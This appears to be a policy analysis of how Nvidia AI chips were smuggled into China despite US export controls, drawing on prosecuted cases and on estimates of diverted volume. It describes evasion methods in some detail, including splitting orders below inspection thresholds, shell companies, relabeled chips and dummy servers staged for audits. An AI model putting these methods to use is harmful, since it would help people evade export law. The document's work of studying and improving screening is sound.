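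*How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls* (Costello, 2026), written for the data company WireScreen, examines more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records. It traces a network of 374 companies and other bodies, including military units, defense universities, shell companies and commercial intermediaries. In some records, American chips were disguised as parts of "domestic" Chinese servers. The number of records is not a count of chips or illegal shipments. WireScreen also sells tools for screening companies, so it benefits commercially when hidden networks look dangerous. C4ADS relied on WireScreen for several ownership links in its fact sheet, which makes the two studies less independent than they appear.

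Neither set of procurement records shows how the chips crossed the border. A university that buys four chips may be buying from a dealer that brought in four hundred. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Nvidia Cloud Partner procured 300 servers with banned AI GPUs* describes invoices showing that the Chinese company Sharetronic sold 276 Super Micro servers and 32 Dell servers to a Shenzhen subsidiary for $92 million. It isn't clear where Sharetronic got the servers, and they could have entered China in one consignment or in a hundred. The size of a purchase inside China is therefore weak evidence of the size of the export shipments behind it.

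### Many small buyers or a few large ones

In 2023, when the reported cases involved tens of chips at a time, Grunewald and Aird described two ways that smuggling might grow by 2025. In one, buyers linked to China would set up many shell companies, each posing as a start-up, trading firm or similar business and buying about 100 chips a year from a distributor. Grunewald and Aird assumed 21 distributors, growing in number by a factor of 1.7, with a 60% chance that each would sell to shell companies and three shell companies buying from each one that did. Multiplying these central values gives about 6,400 chips a year. Their simulation gave an estimate of 1,500, with a 95% interval from 10 to 190,000, which is so wide that neither figure deserves much weight.

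In the other scenario, about two cloud companies would act as fronts. Each would buy about 8,000 chips a year directly from Nvidia or a server maker, rent out a fifth of them to real customers and send the rest to China. The estimate was 14,000 chips a year, again with a very wide interval. Using cloud companies would also be cheaper, adding about 3% to the cost of each chip, compared with 25% for the shell companies. An export enforcement expert told Grunewald and Aird that such a front could go unnoticed for years.

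The cases reported since then look much more like the second pattern. Epoch AI lists twelve, covering about 157,000 allegedly diverted or missing chips, and two of them account for about 130,000. One involves Super Micro servers that allegedly went to China through a Southeast Asian company. Bloomberg's *US Said to Suspect Nvidia Chips Smuggled to Alibaba Via Thailand* (2026) links the allegations to a key company in Thailand's national AI effort.

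The other allegation concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that imported Nvidia hardware worth $4.6 billion between 2022 and 2025. According to C4ADS, its ultimate owners may have ties to China. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 chips, but Nvidia counted about 86,000 at the sites. Epoch AI treats the difference as allegedly diverted or missing, though the chips could be somewhere other than China. Neither allegation is proven.

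Small orders make up little of the publicly known diversion by value. Epoch AI estimates that the Super Micro and Megaspeed hardware was worth about $4.2 billion, and the 50 shipments C4ADS found are worth 0.3% of that. Only two of the twelve cases involve fewer than 400 chips: a merchant in Shenzhen with 60 and a college student with six.

Large cases are easier to find, because few prosecutors or journalists would spend months on a two-server order of 16 chips. But small orders would have to be very common to match the two largest cases. Moving 130,000 chips in two-server orders during 2024 and 2025 would have taken about 8,100 orders, or 78 a week. If each shell company moved 100 chips a year, it would have taken 650 of them operating throughout both years. That seems unlikely, but 65 companies spread over ten countries would be easy to miss, and at the same rate they would have moved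 13,000 chips worth more than $300 million.

Small companies matter more than small orders, because a small company can place a large order. In at least one reported case, a newly formed shell company ordered 2,400 chips. The 2023 analysis assumed that shell companies would buy few chips to avoid attention and that bulk buyers would need a real cloud business. Some of the cases between these two extremes involve brokers and little-known firms that handled hundreds or thousands of chips.

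### Thresholds and exemptions

The Information's *Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling to China Becomes an Industry* (2024) reported that an electrical appliance company in eastern China wanted 300 servers, each with eight H100s, for $120 million. A broker in Malaysia arranged for the company to set up a shell company there that hid the link to its parent. According to a passage that Epoch AI quotes, the order was large enough to trigger a mandatory on-site inspection by Nvidia staff to check that the equipment was properly installed.

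The inspection apparently didn't keep the chips out of China. Epoch AI includes all 2,400 in its list of allegedly diverted chips, which leaves out attempts known to have failed. This isn't too surprising, since a visit to confirm that servers are properly installed shows only where they are that day.

In the Taiwanese case, the order was for 130 servers, far above the threshold. Prosecutors allege that an Nvidia manager told the company the required verification was complete, although the data center lacked the power to run the servers. A threshold can help identify which orders to inspect, but it can't ensure that inspections are honest.

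Lianhe Zaobao's report on the Taiwanese indictment says the inspection rule applies to eight or more servers in a single purchase, while the English-language reports say more than eight. If the rule treats each purchase separately, a customer could buy seven servers in March and seven more in April without an inspection.

The rescinded AI Diffusion Rule had a low-volume exception that would have let a recipient in most countries get up to 26.9 million TPP of chips per calendar year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a license. This would have spared universities, hospitals and small companies a long wait and left BIS more time for the big data centers. An annual limit is harder to get around than a limit per order, but every new recipient would have had its own allowance, so forty shell companies could together have received 68,000 H100s. Exempting small imports from a new verification duty would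 create the same problem. A lower limit would only force smugglers to register more companies, which costs them little.

Suppose a buyer in China wants 2,000 H100s, which would cost about $50 million at the maker's price. A single order would attract an inspection, so the buyer's brokers place 40 orders of 50 chips, or about six servers each, through eight distributors. Over a year, each distributor gets five orders of about $1.25 million each, all from different companies and all below the eight-server threshold.

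The sellers could lower the threshold to four servers, which would catch these orders until the brokers made them smaller, but would also catch honest customers. If there were 50 honest orders of this size for each of the brokers' orders, the sellers would have to make 2,040 visits. At $5,000 each, the visits would cost about $10 million.

Visiting a random 5% of the orders would take about 102 visits and cost around $500,000. The chance of visiting at least one of the brokers' 40 orders would be 87%. If each visit had only an even chance of exposing a false buyer, the chance of exposing at least one would still be 64%. Splitting an order gives inspectors more chances to find part of it, and fully exempting small orders would remove that advantage. But exposing one order accounts for only 50 of the 2,000 chips, and to find the rest, somebody has to connect it to the other 39 orders.

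### Connecting the orders

Smugglers seem to spread their purchases. Grunewald and Fist write that most of the Chinese chip sellers interviewed in news reports said they worked with several distributors and used shell companies abroad. Somebody still has to own those companies, pay for the servers and take delivery. The 40 buyers in the example might share two directors, draw on three bank accounts and send everything through one forwarder's warehouse.

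Payments may be the most useful link. According to court documents described by The Wire China, a company called Fortune Global wired $1.5 million to a US exporter, Hao Global, in January 2025. Two days later, Hao Global's owner paid Lenovo the same amount as a deposit on a $55.6 million order. Fortune Global had no ownership link to another company, Shengda, but somebody had used a Shengda email address to set up Fortune Global's website. A shareholder search would have missed both connections. Lenovo could see only its own customer's deposit, so finding the first payment would have required bank records or questions about where the money came from.

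None of these links is conclusive. Registered owners and shared addresses can mislead, as they can with a single buyer, and a distributor can hide the source of funds by advancing the money itself, which prosecutors say happened in Taiwan. Two buyers using the same global carrier, such as DHL, means nothing, but if forty apparently unrelated buyers use the same two-person forwarding company, that is worth a call.

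A distributor can start with its own records. In the example, it might notice that its five buyers share a payer. Nvidia could see more if it required its distributors and server makers to report their customers. The US government already holds some of the data, because an exporter or its forwarder must usually file a shipment's details electronically before the goods leave the United States. BIS, the Census Bureau and Customs and Border Protection can search these filings, but the public can't, for commercial and national-security reasons. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS could give accredited auditors secure access to the relevant filings.

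The filings wouldn't cover a server shipped from a factory in Taiwan to a distributor in Singapore, because it isn't exported from the United States. They also wouldn't cover a later resale within Malaysia. License applications should now give BIS some of this information for the five countries in the November 2026 rule, but not for ordinary sales to India. Grunewald and Fist propose that BIS require notification of all exports, reexports and ownership transfers of controlled AI chips. BIS could then add up a buyer's purchases from different sellers, which no single seller can do. The notifications could also supply data for a registry of individual chips.

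Sellers have good reasons not to pool their records themselves. A reseller may fear that a distributor will take its customers. Distributors compete with each other, and exchanging customer names, quantities and prices could help them divide up the market. A joint refusal to supply a company might look like an illegal boycott. Sellers could reduce these risks by reporting separately to BIS or an independent body, which would tell a seller only that a buyer needs another look. Some honest buyers would still face extra scrutiny. Grunewald and Aird's impression is that distributors generally don't stock large quantities of AI chips, so a legitimate customer may need to order from several of them.

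Sellers' records are often hard to match. Sellers may spell the same company's name differently, disagree on whether to record the reseller or the end user as the customer, and count servers rather than chips. Exact matching would miss many links, while loose matching would produce false ones. In the example, suppose loose matching found 30 of the brokers' 40 orders and wrongly flagged 2% of the 2,000 honest ones. Investigators would have 70 orders to look into instead of 2,040. If it wrongly flagged 10%, they would have 230, including 200 from honest customers.

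## How the checks failed in prosecuted cases

Prosecutors in the United States and Taiwan have described seven cases in enough detail to compare them with the checks a seller is supposed to make. Four involve small American companies that sent, or allegedly sent, chips to China. In another, a $170 million order never shipped. In the remaining two, prosecutors allege that people working for Super Micro or Nvidia helped the buyer.

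Prosecutors write court papers to show that the accused committed a crime, so they often leave out which checks the seller ran. A seller may have run checks that don't appear in the record.

### Janford Realtor

Janford Realtor, a company in Tampa, Florida, never took part in a real estate transaction, according to the Justice Department. Prosecutors allege that its owners, Mathew Ho and Tony Li, used it from September 2023 as a front to buy Nvidia chips and export them to China through Malaysia and Thailand. They and a third man, Harry Chen, allegedly found customers in China before placing orders through Janford and another US company, according to Fortune (2025).

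A real estate company has no obvious use for hundreds of AI chips, so a seller comparing the buyer's business with its order should have questioned the sale immediately. Maruccia writes in *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China* that suppliers were reportedly paid by wire from China. A seller could have noticed both warning signs without visiting the buyer.

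But one of the accused, Brian Raymond of Huntsville, Alabama, was a seller. He allegedly supplied chips through his electronics company for illegal export and received $2 million from Janford. Fortune describes him as the owner of a distributor licensed to sell Nvidia chips. Raymond's supplier would have seen an electronics company buying electronics, and checking only the immediate customer would not have revealed Janford. In a small firm, the owner may also decide whether a customer passes, so a dishonest owner can skip the checks.

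The first two of the four alleged exports took 400 A100s to China. Law enforcement stopped the other two, which involved ten HP supercomputers with H100s and a separate batch of 50 H200s. Maruccia reports that after the arrests, Nvidia spokesman John Rizzo said the company's "rigorous" export controls covered even resales of older chips. If the indictment is right, those controls did not stop the 400 A100s from reaching China.

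The four men have faced charges since November 2025. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China*, published on 1 December 2026, still describes Janford's role as an allegation.

### Hao Global and the relabeled chips

The Houston case is better established because Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty on 10 October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export activities. The Justice Department says they exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025.

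Hao Global bought the chips from a supplier in North Carolina, evidently Lenovo. Hao Global had been dormant from 2014 until October 2024, according to Covering Katy, and its office was a vacant suite. The local US Attorney, Nicholas Ganjei, called it a shell company with "virtually no assets or resources", as quoted in KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025).

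Hao Global was incorporated before October 2022, so it passes BIS's test for buyers incorporated after that date. Other checks would have worked better. The company had no history of buying AI chips, a visitor to its address would have found an empty room, and its accounts could not have shown how it would pay for tens of millions of dollars' worth of hardware. According to Ganjei, the money came from companies and people with ties to China, through more than $50 million in wire transfers.

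The supplier had Hsu acknowledge the export rules in writing, but this didn't stop him. Because the sale was domestic, the government had no license application to review.

Hao Global paid about $53 million, and roughly $50 million worth of chips reached China. Agents intercepted some of the rest, including a shipment in Atlanta.

The investigation also led to a warehouse in New Jersey. In *Criminal Complaint*, BIS agent O'Neill (2025) alleges that Fanyue Gong, the owner of a Brooklyn technology company, hired workers to cover Nvidia labels with labels for "SANDKYAN". Agents searched for a company or brand of that name and found none. The export filings described the goods as adapters. The shipper left the export classification number blank and declared that no license was required. The stated destination was an air freight facility near Toronto.

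Two logistics companies handled the goods without stopping them. One ran the New Jersey warehouse and worked for a logistics company in China. The Chinese company's orders typically gave the number, weight and dimensions of the pallets but not their contents. The warehouse company's representative saw that the products were marked "Nvidia" while so-called engineers were inspecting them. The other, a shipping company in New York, filed the export declarations, which named a Colorado company as the exporter. Agents who went to the Colorado company's address found a co-working space where nobody knew of the company. They also found no valid bank account or business activity.

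The shipping company could have checked the Colorado address as easily as the agents did, but the false filings continued from 12 March to at least 13 May 2025. A computer can also easily detect a blank classification number, but many ordinary goods need no license, so a filter would have to pick out the suspicious ones.

One invoice in the warehouse listed an Australian company as the buyer of 100 H200s from a US supplier and Australia as the final destination. If the supplier relied on that invoice, it had a plausible foreign customer in a country to which exports needed no license, while the chips were in New Jersey to be relabeled.

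On 10 May 2025, the warehouse company's representative told agents that 14 pallets were there and another 26 were on the way. Two days later, an undercover agent asked a worker there why he was changing the labels, and the worker said it was for "export purposes". Agents then removed goods worth more than $30 million. They had probably traced some of Hao Global's purchases to the warehouse company, which had received one of Hao Global's shipments in March.

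The Justice Department alleges in a complaint that Benlin Yuan, the president of a Virginia IT company with a parent in Beijing, helped prepare a false compliance story to persuade BIS to release the goods. He also allegedly told an employee not to put false labels on a separate batch of chips because they might look suspicious. A seller that asks a buyer to explain a red flag may get a similar false story.

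Gong is charged with conspiring to smuggle goods and Yuan with conspiring to violate export control law, according to Arnold & Porter (2025). Hsu was free on bond after his plea, and his sentencing was originally set for 18 February 2026.

In a Houston prosecution, presumably of Gong or Yuan, Judge Kenneth Hoyt ordered prosecutors in June 2026 to hand over internal White House communications about President Trump's decision to allow some Nvidia sales to China. He had indicated he would dismiss the case if they didn't, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Trump's China-Nvidia Dealing Threatens DOJ Chip Smuggling Trial* (2026). Prosecutors argued that the communications were privileged. Bloomberg Law's *Judge in Nvidia Suit Withdraws Demand for White House Records* (2026) reports that Hoyt withdrew the demand and delayed the trial on 15 June. A later change in policy can evidently complicate a prosecution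 over earlier shipments, even though the old rules applied when the goods left.

### Two Los Angeles exporters with customers abroad

ALX Solutions operated from a strip-mall office in El Monte, near Los Angeles. Its founders set it up weeks after the October 2022 controls, according to Wccftech's *U.S. Bust Snares Duo Behind Secret GPU Pipeline Feeding China's AI Factories*. Over the next twenty months it allegedly made 21 shipments, often through Singapore or Malaysia, and declared them as ordinary video cards that needed no license.

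ALX said the 205 H100s it obtained were for an end user in Singapore, but US authorities couldn't find that company at its stated address. ALX was also the kind of newly formed company that BIS's incorporation test flags, although BIS didn't publish that test in its AI chip guidance until 2025.

The missing customer is the clearest example in these cases of a failure that a cheap check might have prevented. Paying someone in Singapore to visit the address might have cost $1,000, compared with about $5 million for 205 H100s at $25,000 per chip.

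In June 2026 a Los Angeles court sentenced a Chinese national to a year and a day in prison for conspiring to export AI chips to China (Clough, 2026, *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme*). The defendant was probably one of the two people accused in the ALX case.

Earthmade Computer, in the nearby City of Industry, is a more recent and much larger case. Its owner, Greg Lui, allegedly sold servers worth more than $300 million to buyers in China, including the Chinese government, while telling suppliers that the end users were in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore. A computer company has an obvious reason to buy servers, so checking whether its orders fit its business would have raised fewer questions than at Janford.

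One order, worth about $7.6 million, was for 27 servers with H100s. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026), a packing list showed them shipping from the Los Angeles area to Kuala Lumpur. Soon afterwards, one of Lui's alleged co-conspirators emailed a Malaysian government official that all 27 had gone to China. If that was true, the official knew more about the servers' whereabouts than their manufacturer did. It isn't clear whether the official passed the information on or US investigators found the email later.

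Prosecutors also say that Earthmade received more than $176 million in 2024 from two shipping companies in Malaysia. A shipping company has little use for AI servers, so anyone who saw these payments should have asked who the real customer was. But the manufacturers, like Hao Global's supplier, would normally have seen only what their own customer paid them.

Lui and others allegedly gave manufacturers documents that misstated the final destination and so hid the need for a license, according to NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China*.

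A grand jury indicted Lui in September 2026, and agents arrested him on 1 October. He faces charges of conspiring to violate export controls, smuggling, and conspiring to launder money. Prosecutors asked the court to hold him without bail. The allegations are unproven.

### The order from Georgia that didn't ship

The Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* describes an order placed by Tommy Shad English, who ran an IT company in Georgia. In October 2023, on behalf of a company in Thailand, he ordered 750 servers for about $170 million from a hardware company in California. Of these, 600 contained chips that needed a license for export to China. English signed a certification that the servers weren't going there, and in January 2024 he paid more than $20 million towards them.

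Prosecutors allege that English was working with Matthew Kelly, who ran a small company in New York, and Stanley Yi Zheng, whose company was in Hong Kong. In June 2023 Kelly told the others that the seller wanted more details about English's company, including its customers and revenue. English replied that he had faked those details weeks earlier. If that message means what it seems to, the seller's request produced only more false information.

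English then made the mistake of asking the seller to add Zheng and Kelly to their email thread about an upcoming compliance review. The seller pointed out that Zheng's company was in China and said it was "odd" that nobody from the Thai company was included. In early February 2024, the chip designer, almost certainly Nvidia, tried to verify the end user in Thailand and couldn't.

Nvidia employees expressed suspicions about the sale, according to CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*. The seller, which CRN identifies as probably Super Micro, put the order on hold and refunded the money. In April 2024 English tried again with a second Thai company and another signed end-user certificate, but that order also failed.

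Nvidia told CRN that the case shows "our due diligence process works well". It does show that two companies asked sensible questions and turned down a very large order, even after taking a deposit. But the order had been pending for more than three months, and the seller became concerned partly because English had brought a Chinese contact into the conversation. Nvidia's attempt to contact the Thai company might well have stopped the order anyway, but Nvidia would have been less likely to make that attempt for an order of two servers.

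In one message, English asked for written assurance that nothing illegal was going on, because he couldn't risk his partnership with the seller. This suggests the threat of losing access to hardware has some effect on established resellers, although prosecutors allege it didn't stop English. A shell company set up for one purchase has no such partnership to lose.

In early 2024, BIS also received an anonymous email with screenshots of messages between English, Zheng and others. Prosecutors did not charge the three men until March 2026, a month after agents seized Kelly's phone at Newark airport and found the group's messages on it. In the two years between the failed order and the charges, another seller who searched public records for English's company would probably have found nothing about the order.

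### Super Micro and the dummy servers

The Super Micro indictment is dated 17 March 2026, and a New York court unsealed it two days later, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). It names Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder, director and senior vice president of Super Micro; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker.

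The buyer, a Southeast Asian company that prosecutors call Company-1, bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025 and claimed to be their end user. According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, Liaw and Chang told Company-1's executives to place the orders and helped them create false records for Super Micro's compliance team. The servers often went from the United States to Super Micro's facilities in Taiwan and then to Company-1. A logistics company repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China.

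The defendants allegedly grew bolder over time. Between late April and mid-May 2025, servers worth at least $510 million went to China. At $300,000 each, roughly the price in the Earthmade and Georgia cases, that would be about 1,700 servers.

Unlike many sellers, Super Micro checked on the goods after delivery. Its compliance team audited Company-1's servers more than once, and the conspirators allegedly answered its questions with false leases and end-user records. For an audit in August 2025, they filled a rented warehouse with nonworking replicas in the right boxes. The team recorded 2,107 servers, according to EconoTimes, but the real ones had allegedly already gone to China. EconoTimes also reports that one auditor was staying with a buyer in Southeast Asia. If that buyer was Company-1, it would be hard to call the audit independent.

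The auditors had reason to be suspicious even without opening a box. AI servers lose value quickly, so a company that had paid hundreds of millions of dollars for them would want to use them, and thousands sitting in storage needed a good explanation. Once installed, 2,107 servers drawing about 10 kilowatts each would need more than 20 megawatts of power. Auditors could have asked an electricity supplier or a data center operator whether Company-1 had arranged for that much.

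The Commerce Department then arranged its own inspection for 19 December 2025. The day before, surveillance cameras recorded Sun and others preparing dummy servers and using a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers. An inspector who compared the stickers with a list would have found that they matched. During the inspection, Sun allegedly answered questions while posing as an assistant at a law firm that represented the buyer. An inspector could have asked him for identification and called the firm, but the false labels were harder to detect because the conspirators had prepared them to pass a serial-number check.

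Sun has since pleaded guilty to four counts. They include conspiring to violate export controls and to obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. His plea agreement, which EconoTimes dates to 12 November 2026, requires him to provide information and testimony if prosecutors ask. He is under home detention in New York, and the court will sentence him on 8 September 2027.

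Sun's plea makes the allegation of a diversion scheme much more credible, but it doesn't prove the charges against Liaw and Chang. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is free on a $5 million bond, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*. He is due in court on 3 May 2027. Chang remains a fugitive in Taiwan.

Super Micro is not a defendant. The company said in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) that the alleged conduct broke its policies and was an attempt to get around its compliance controls. It ended its relationship with Sun and put Liaw and Chang on leave, and has since cut ties with them too. A review by its board found no evidence that current senior managers knew of the scheme, according to UA.News' *Supermicro appoints Mark Long as CFO*. The company has received a grand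 jury subpoena about its compliance program and internal controls.

In November 2026, Singapore's Home Affairs Ministry said Super Micro had given only limited cooperation to a separate investigation there, according to Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer*. Super Micro replied that it had been responsive.

### What insider help changes

The usual checks depend on the seller wanting to know the truth about the buyer. An insider at the seller can tell the buyer which documents the compliance team will ask for, what answers it will accept and when it plans to visit. A senior insider can also vouch for the buyer, and a compliance officer may hesitate to challenge a co-founder of the company over its records.

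An insider also makes seemingly independent evidence less reliable. Suppose a compliance officer receives an end-user certificate from the buyer and a note from the sales team saying they have met the buyer and seen the site. If a salesperson helped write the certificate, the note does not independently confirm it. The officer needs evidence that neither the buyer nor the sales team supplied.

In the Taiwanese case, the alleged insider worked for the chip designer, Nvidia, rather than the server maker. This manager allegedly vouched for a data center that didn't have enough power. Prosecutors in Keelung issued the indictment on 24 August 2026 and allege that 74 of the 130 Nvidia B300 servers entered China. The charges are unproven.

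In the Georgia case, Nvidia's separate check of the end user helped the seller. If the Taiwanese prosecutors are right, a similar check in their case gave false assurance because the manager who reported the result was dishonest. A photograph of the installed servers wouldn't have solved this if the same manager had supplied it. A second person who contacted the data center might have learned about the power shortage.

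But insiders also make a scheme more fragile, because each one could make a mistake or cooperate with prosecutors. The Super Micro case allegedly involved employees, brokers, executives at Company-1 and a logistics company, who coordinated through encrypted messages. Sun has now agreed to cooperate. The sole owner of a shell company needs far fewer people. So although insider help may make diversion harder for a compliance team to detect, it may also help prosecutors prove the case once they have found one participant.

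Super Micro's position that individuals broke its rules would not necessarily protect it. Under US law, a company can generally be criminally liable for what its employees do within the scope of their jobs and at least partly for its benefit. But prosecutors have considerable discretion over whether to charge a company, and they consider the quality of its compliance program among other factors.

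### Where the warnings came from

The table compares what is publicly known about each case with the main screening steps. Apart from the guilty pleas of Hsu, Hao Global and Sun, it relies largely on allegations.

| Case | Company and premises | Business and money | Signed papers | Check of end user or site | Who noticed a problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Janford Realtor | Florida company with a real estate name | No real estate business, money from China | False destinations | None reported | Law enforcement stopped two of four exports |
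| Hao Global | Dormant for a decade, vacant suite | Almost no assets, money tied to China | Buyer acknowledged export rules | None reported | Federal agents |
| ALX Solutions | Formed weeks after the 2022 controls, strip-mall office | Little trading history | Goods declared as ordinary video cards | Singapore end user not at its address | US authorities |
| Earthmade Computer | Computer company in California | Money from Malaysian shipping companies | False end users and destinations | None reported | Unclear, but a Malaysian official received an email about 27 servers |
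| Georgia order | IT company in Georgia | Chinese contact on emails | Two false certifications | Nvidia couldn't verify the Thai customer | Seller, Nvidia and an anonymous tipster |
| Super Micro | Company in Southeast Asia | $2.5 billion of orders in two years | False end-user records and leases | Audits and an inspection met dummy servers | Unclear |
| Taiwan | Data center without enough power | Order for 130 servers | Nvidia manager allegedly confirmed verification | Verification allegedly not genuine | Unclear |

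Signed documents stopped none of these orders. In several cases, easily found facts about the buyer, such as Janford's line of business or Hao Global's empty office, didn't fit the order. The available accounts don't show whether the sellers missed these facts, accepted an explanation or never looked.

Grunewald argues that the decisive warning in known cases came from outside the seller's routine checks. The Houston and ALX cases fit this well. Federal agents found the relabeled goods in the first, and US authorities couldn't find the Singapore customer in the second. Janford also fits, because a supplier accused of joining the scheme was unlikely to report it. In the Earthmade and Super Micro cases, the manufacturers' checks didn't prevent the alleged diversion, but it isn't clear what first alerted investigators. Nvidia said after Lui's arrest that its work with law enforcement had led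 to prosecutions, so some of the warnings may have come from the industry.

The Georgia case goes against Grunewald's claim. The seller and Nvidia both noticed problems and stopped the sale before any servers shipped. The anonymous outside tip may have started the criminal investigation, but according to the published account it didn't stop the order. The claim therefore seems to hold for most of the diversions that succeeded, but not for the clearest case of one that failed.

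This pattern would appear even if sellers' checks usually worked. When a check before the sale catches a false buyer, the seller keeps the chips and there is often no crime that prosecutors can easily prove. Prosecuted cases of completed diversion are therefore nearly all cases in which the seller's first checks failed and somebody else discovered the diversion later. If sellers turned away 90 of every 100 false buyers and prosecutors caught two of the ten who got through, the court records would contain two failures and none of the 90 successes.

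The same problem affects comparisons between the checks. Forged certificates appear in many of these cases, but that could be because smugglers who couldn't produce one gave up or went to another seller. Some sellers may have refused Janford or Hao Global before others accepted them, but a refused sale normally leaves no public record. The Georgia order is an exception because the tipster, the messages on Kelly's phone and the size of the order gave prosecutors a case even though no shipment was completed.

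The five US prosecutions that EconoTimes reviewed have 14 defendants and have so far produced guilty pleas, judgments and one decision excluding key evidence. EconoTimes doesn't name the case in which the evidence was excluded. That decision is separate from the Houston dispute over White House records, which concerned what prosecutors had to disclose to the defense. Losing key evidence could lead to an acquittal even if the chips did reach China, so the number of convictions may understate how often the checks failed in prosecuted cases.

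## How often screening catches diversion

Court records can't show how often sellers' checks work, and the figures quoted as detection rates usually measure something else.

Diversion can be caught at three stages, each with its own rate. The refusal rate is the share of would-be diverters that sellers turn away before anything ships, as happened with the Georgia order. The interception rate is the share of diverted shipments that authorities stop on the way, such as the last two shipments in the Janford case. The discovery rate is the share of completed diversion that investigators or journalists later uncover, usually when the chips are already in China.

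These rates can differ a lot. Suppose 100 companies try to divert chips. Sellers refuse 40 of them, authorities stop four of the remaining 60 shipments, and investigators later learn about 14 of the 56 that arrive. The refusal rate is 40%, the interception rate about 7% and the discovery rate 25%. The discovery rate covers only shipments that arrived, so it doesn't mean that sellers catch a quarter of diverters or that three-quarters of all attempts go undetected.

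No chip designer, server maker or distributor appears to have published its refusal rate. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) relays a statement from Nvidia that its due diligence has led to prosecutions of would-be smugglers, but the statement contains no figures. A seller could easily count the orders it refuses, but it couldn't use that count to work out what share of diverters it catches, because it doesn't know how many of the refused buyers were honest or how many of the approved ones were diverters. A company that refused 200 buyers last year might have stopped 150 diverters or none.

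### Estimates of how much gets through

The most detailed estimate of completed diversion is Epoch AI's, from April 2026. Its median is that smugglers had moved the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of China's AI computing power and 3% of the world's, or roughly what the American AI company xAI had at the time. The estimate covers only hardware that physically entered China, so it excludes computing time that Chinese companies rent abroad.

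Epoch AI estimated chip smuggling into China using two methods, one starting with chips that leave legitimate supply chains outside China and the other with dealers who sell them inside China. Every smuggled chip has to leave a supply chain and then reach a user, so the two methods should give similar estimates.

The diversion method starts with Epoch AI's twelve alleged cases, which total about 282,000 H100-equivalents. These cases exclude failed attempts, so they can't be used to estimate how often sellers refuse. Epoch AI then discounts the total in case some allegations are false or exaggerated. It assumes that reporting is about 80% accurate overall, that between half and all of the $2.5 billion of Super Micro servers reached China, and that between none and 50,000 of the missing Megaspeed chips did. Finally, it scales the result up to account for unreported diversion, using a discovery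 rate with a median of about 25%. This gives a median estimate of 530,000 H100-equivalents.

A rough calculation with single numbers shows how much the estimate depends on that last step. Three-quarters of the Super Micro total, half of the Megaspeed total and all of the smaller cases add up to about 190,000 H100-equivalents, and 80% of that is about 150,000. If those 150,000 are a quarter of all diversion, the full amount is about 600,000, which is close to Epoch AI's figure. If they are a tenth, the full amount is about 1.5 million, and if they are 80%, it is about 190,000.

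Nobody has measured this discovery rate for AI chips. Epoch AI says in a note that its choice of rate was influenced by evidence that 25% of tax evasion and 33% of corporate fraud is detected. It expects a higher rate than for some other illicit trades because catching a repeat offender can also expose earlier shipments.

The comparison with tax evasion could overstate or understate how often diversion is caught. Tax authorities receive returns from most taxpayers and can often check them against reports from employers and banks, while BIS has no comparable record of who holds AI chips. This suggests a lower detection rate for chips. But a few very large schemes may account for most of the diverted chips, and a scheme with hundreds of participants and billions of dollars in sales is hard to keep secret. In that case, the share of diverted chips discovered could be well above the share of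 schemes discovered.

Epoch AI also gives two ranges for the rate, 10% to 80% in the main text and 10% to 60% in a note. In the rough calculation, lowering the top of the range from 80% to 60% raises the lowest total from 190,000 to about 250,000. This increase is small compared with the uncertainty about whether the rate is nearer 10% or 50%.

Discovery also takes time. Epoch AI notes a long gap between BIS's hold on Super Micro's shipments to Company-1 and the indictment that made the allegations public. Some 2025 diversion may therefore already be under investigation but missing from the database.

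The resale method multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each one sells. The Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 dealers in 2024 and contacted 25 of them. Epoch AI uses a range of 38 to 150 dealers for that year and assumes each sells between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. It raises the upper limit on sales for April to July 2025, when the United States had cut off sales of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with the earlier rules. It also adds an allowance for companies that import chips without a dealer. The resulting estimate has a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents, with an interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

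This method partly checks the 25% discovery rate, because it doesn't rely on one. If 700,000 H100-equivalents reached China and the known cases account for about 150,000, the discovery rate was about 21%. But the resale interval is wide enough to fit any rate from about 7% to 65%.

Epoch AI combines the methods by averaging their simulated results, giving more weight to diversion. Both sets of results include a few very high values, which pull the averages up, so the combined median is 660,000, higher than the 615,000 midpoint between the two medians. Averaging also narrows the interval, which is justified only if the two methods make mostly unrelated errors. The methods share several cases and rely on much of the same journalism, so the true uncertainty is probably larger than the published interval.

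### How the other estimates compare

Two other estimates give somewhat lower totals. Grunewald and Fist, writing for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips into China in 2024. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses that figure for 2024 and adds 312,000 H100-equivalents for 2025.

| Estimate | Period | Median | 90% interval |
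|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 2024 | 140,000 chips | About 20,000 to 800,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 159,000 H100-equivalents | 64,000 to 419,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2025 | 312,000 H100-equivalents | 176,000 to 565,000 |
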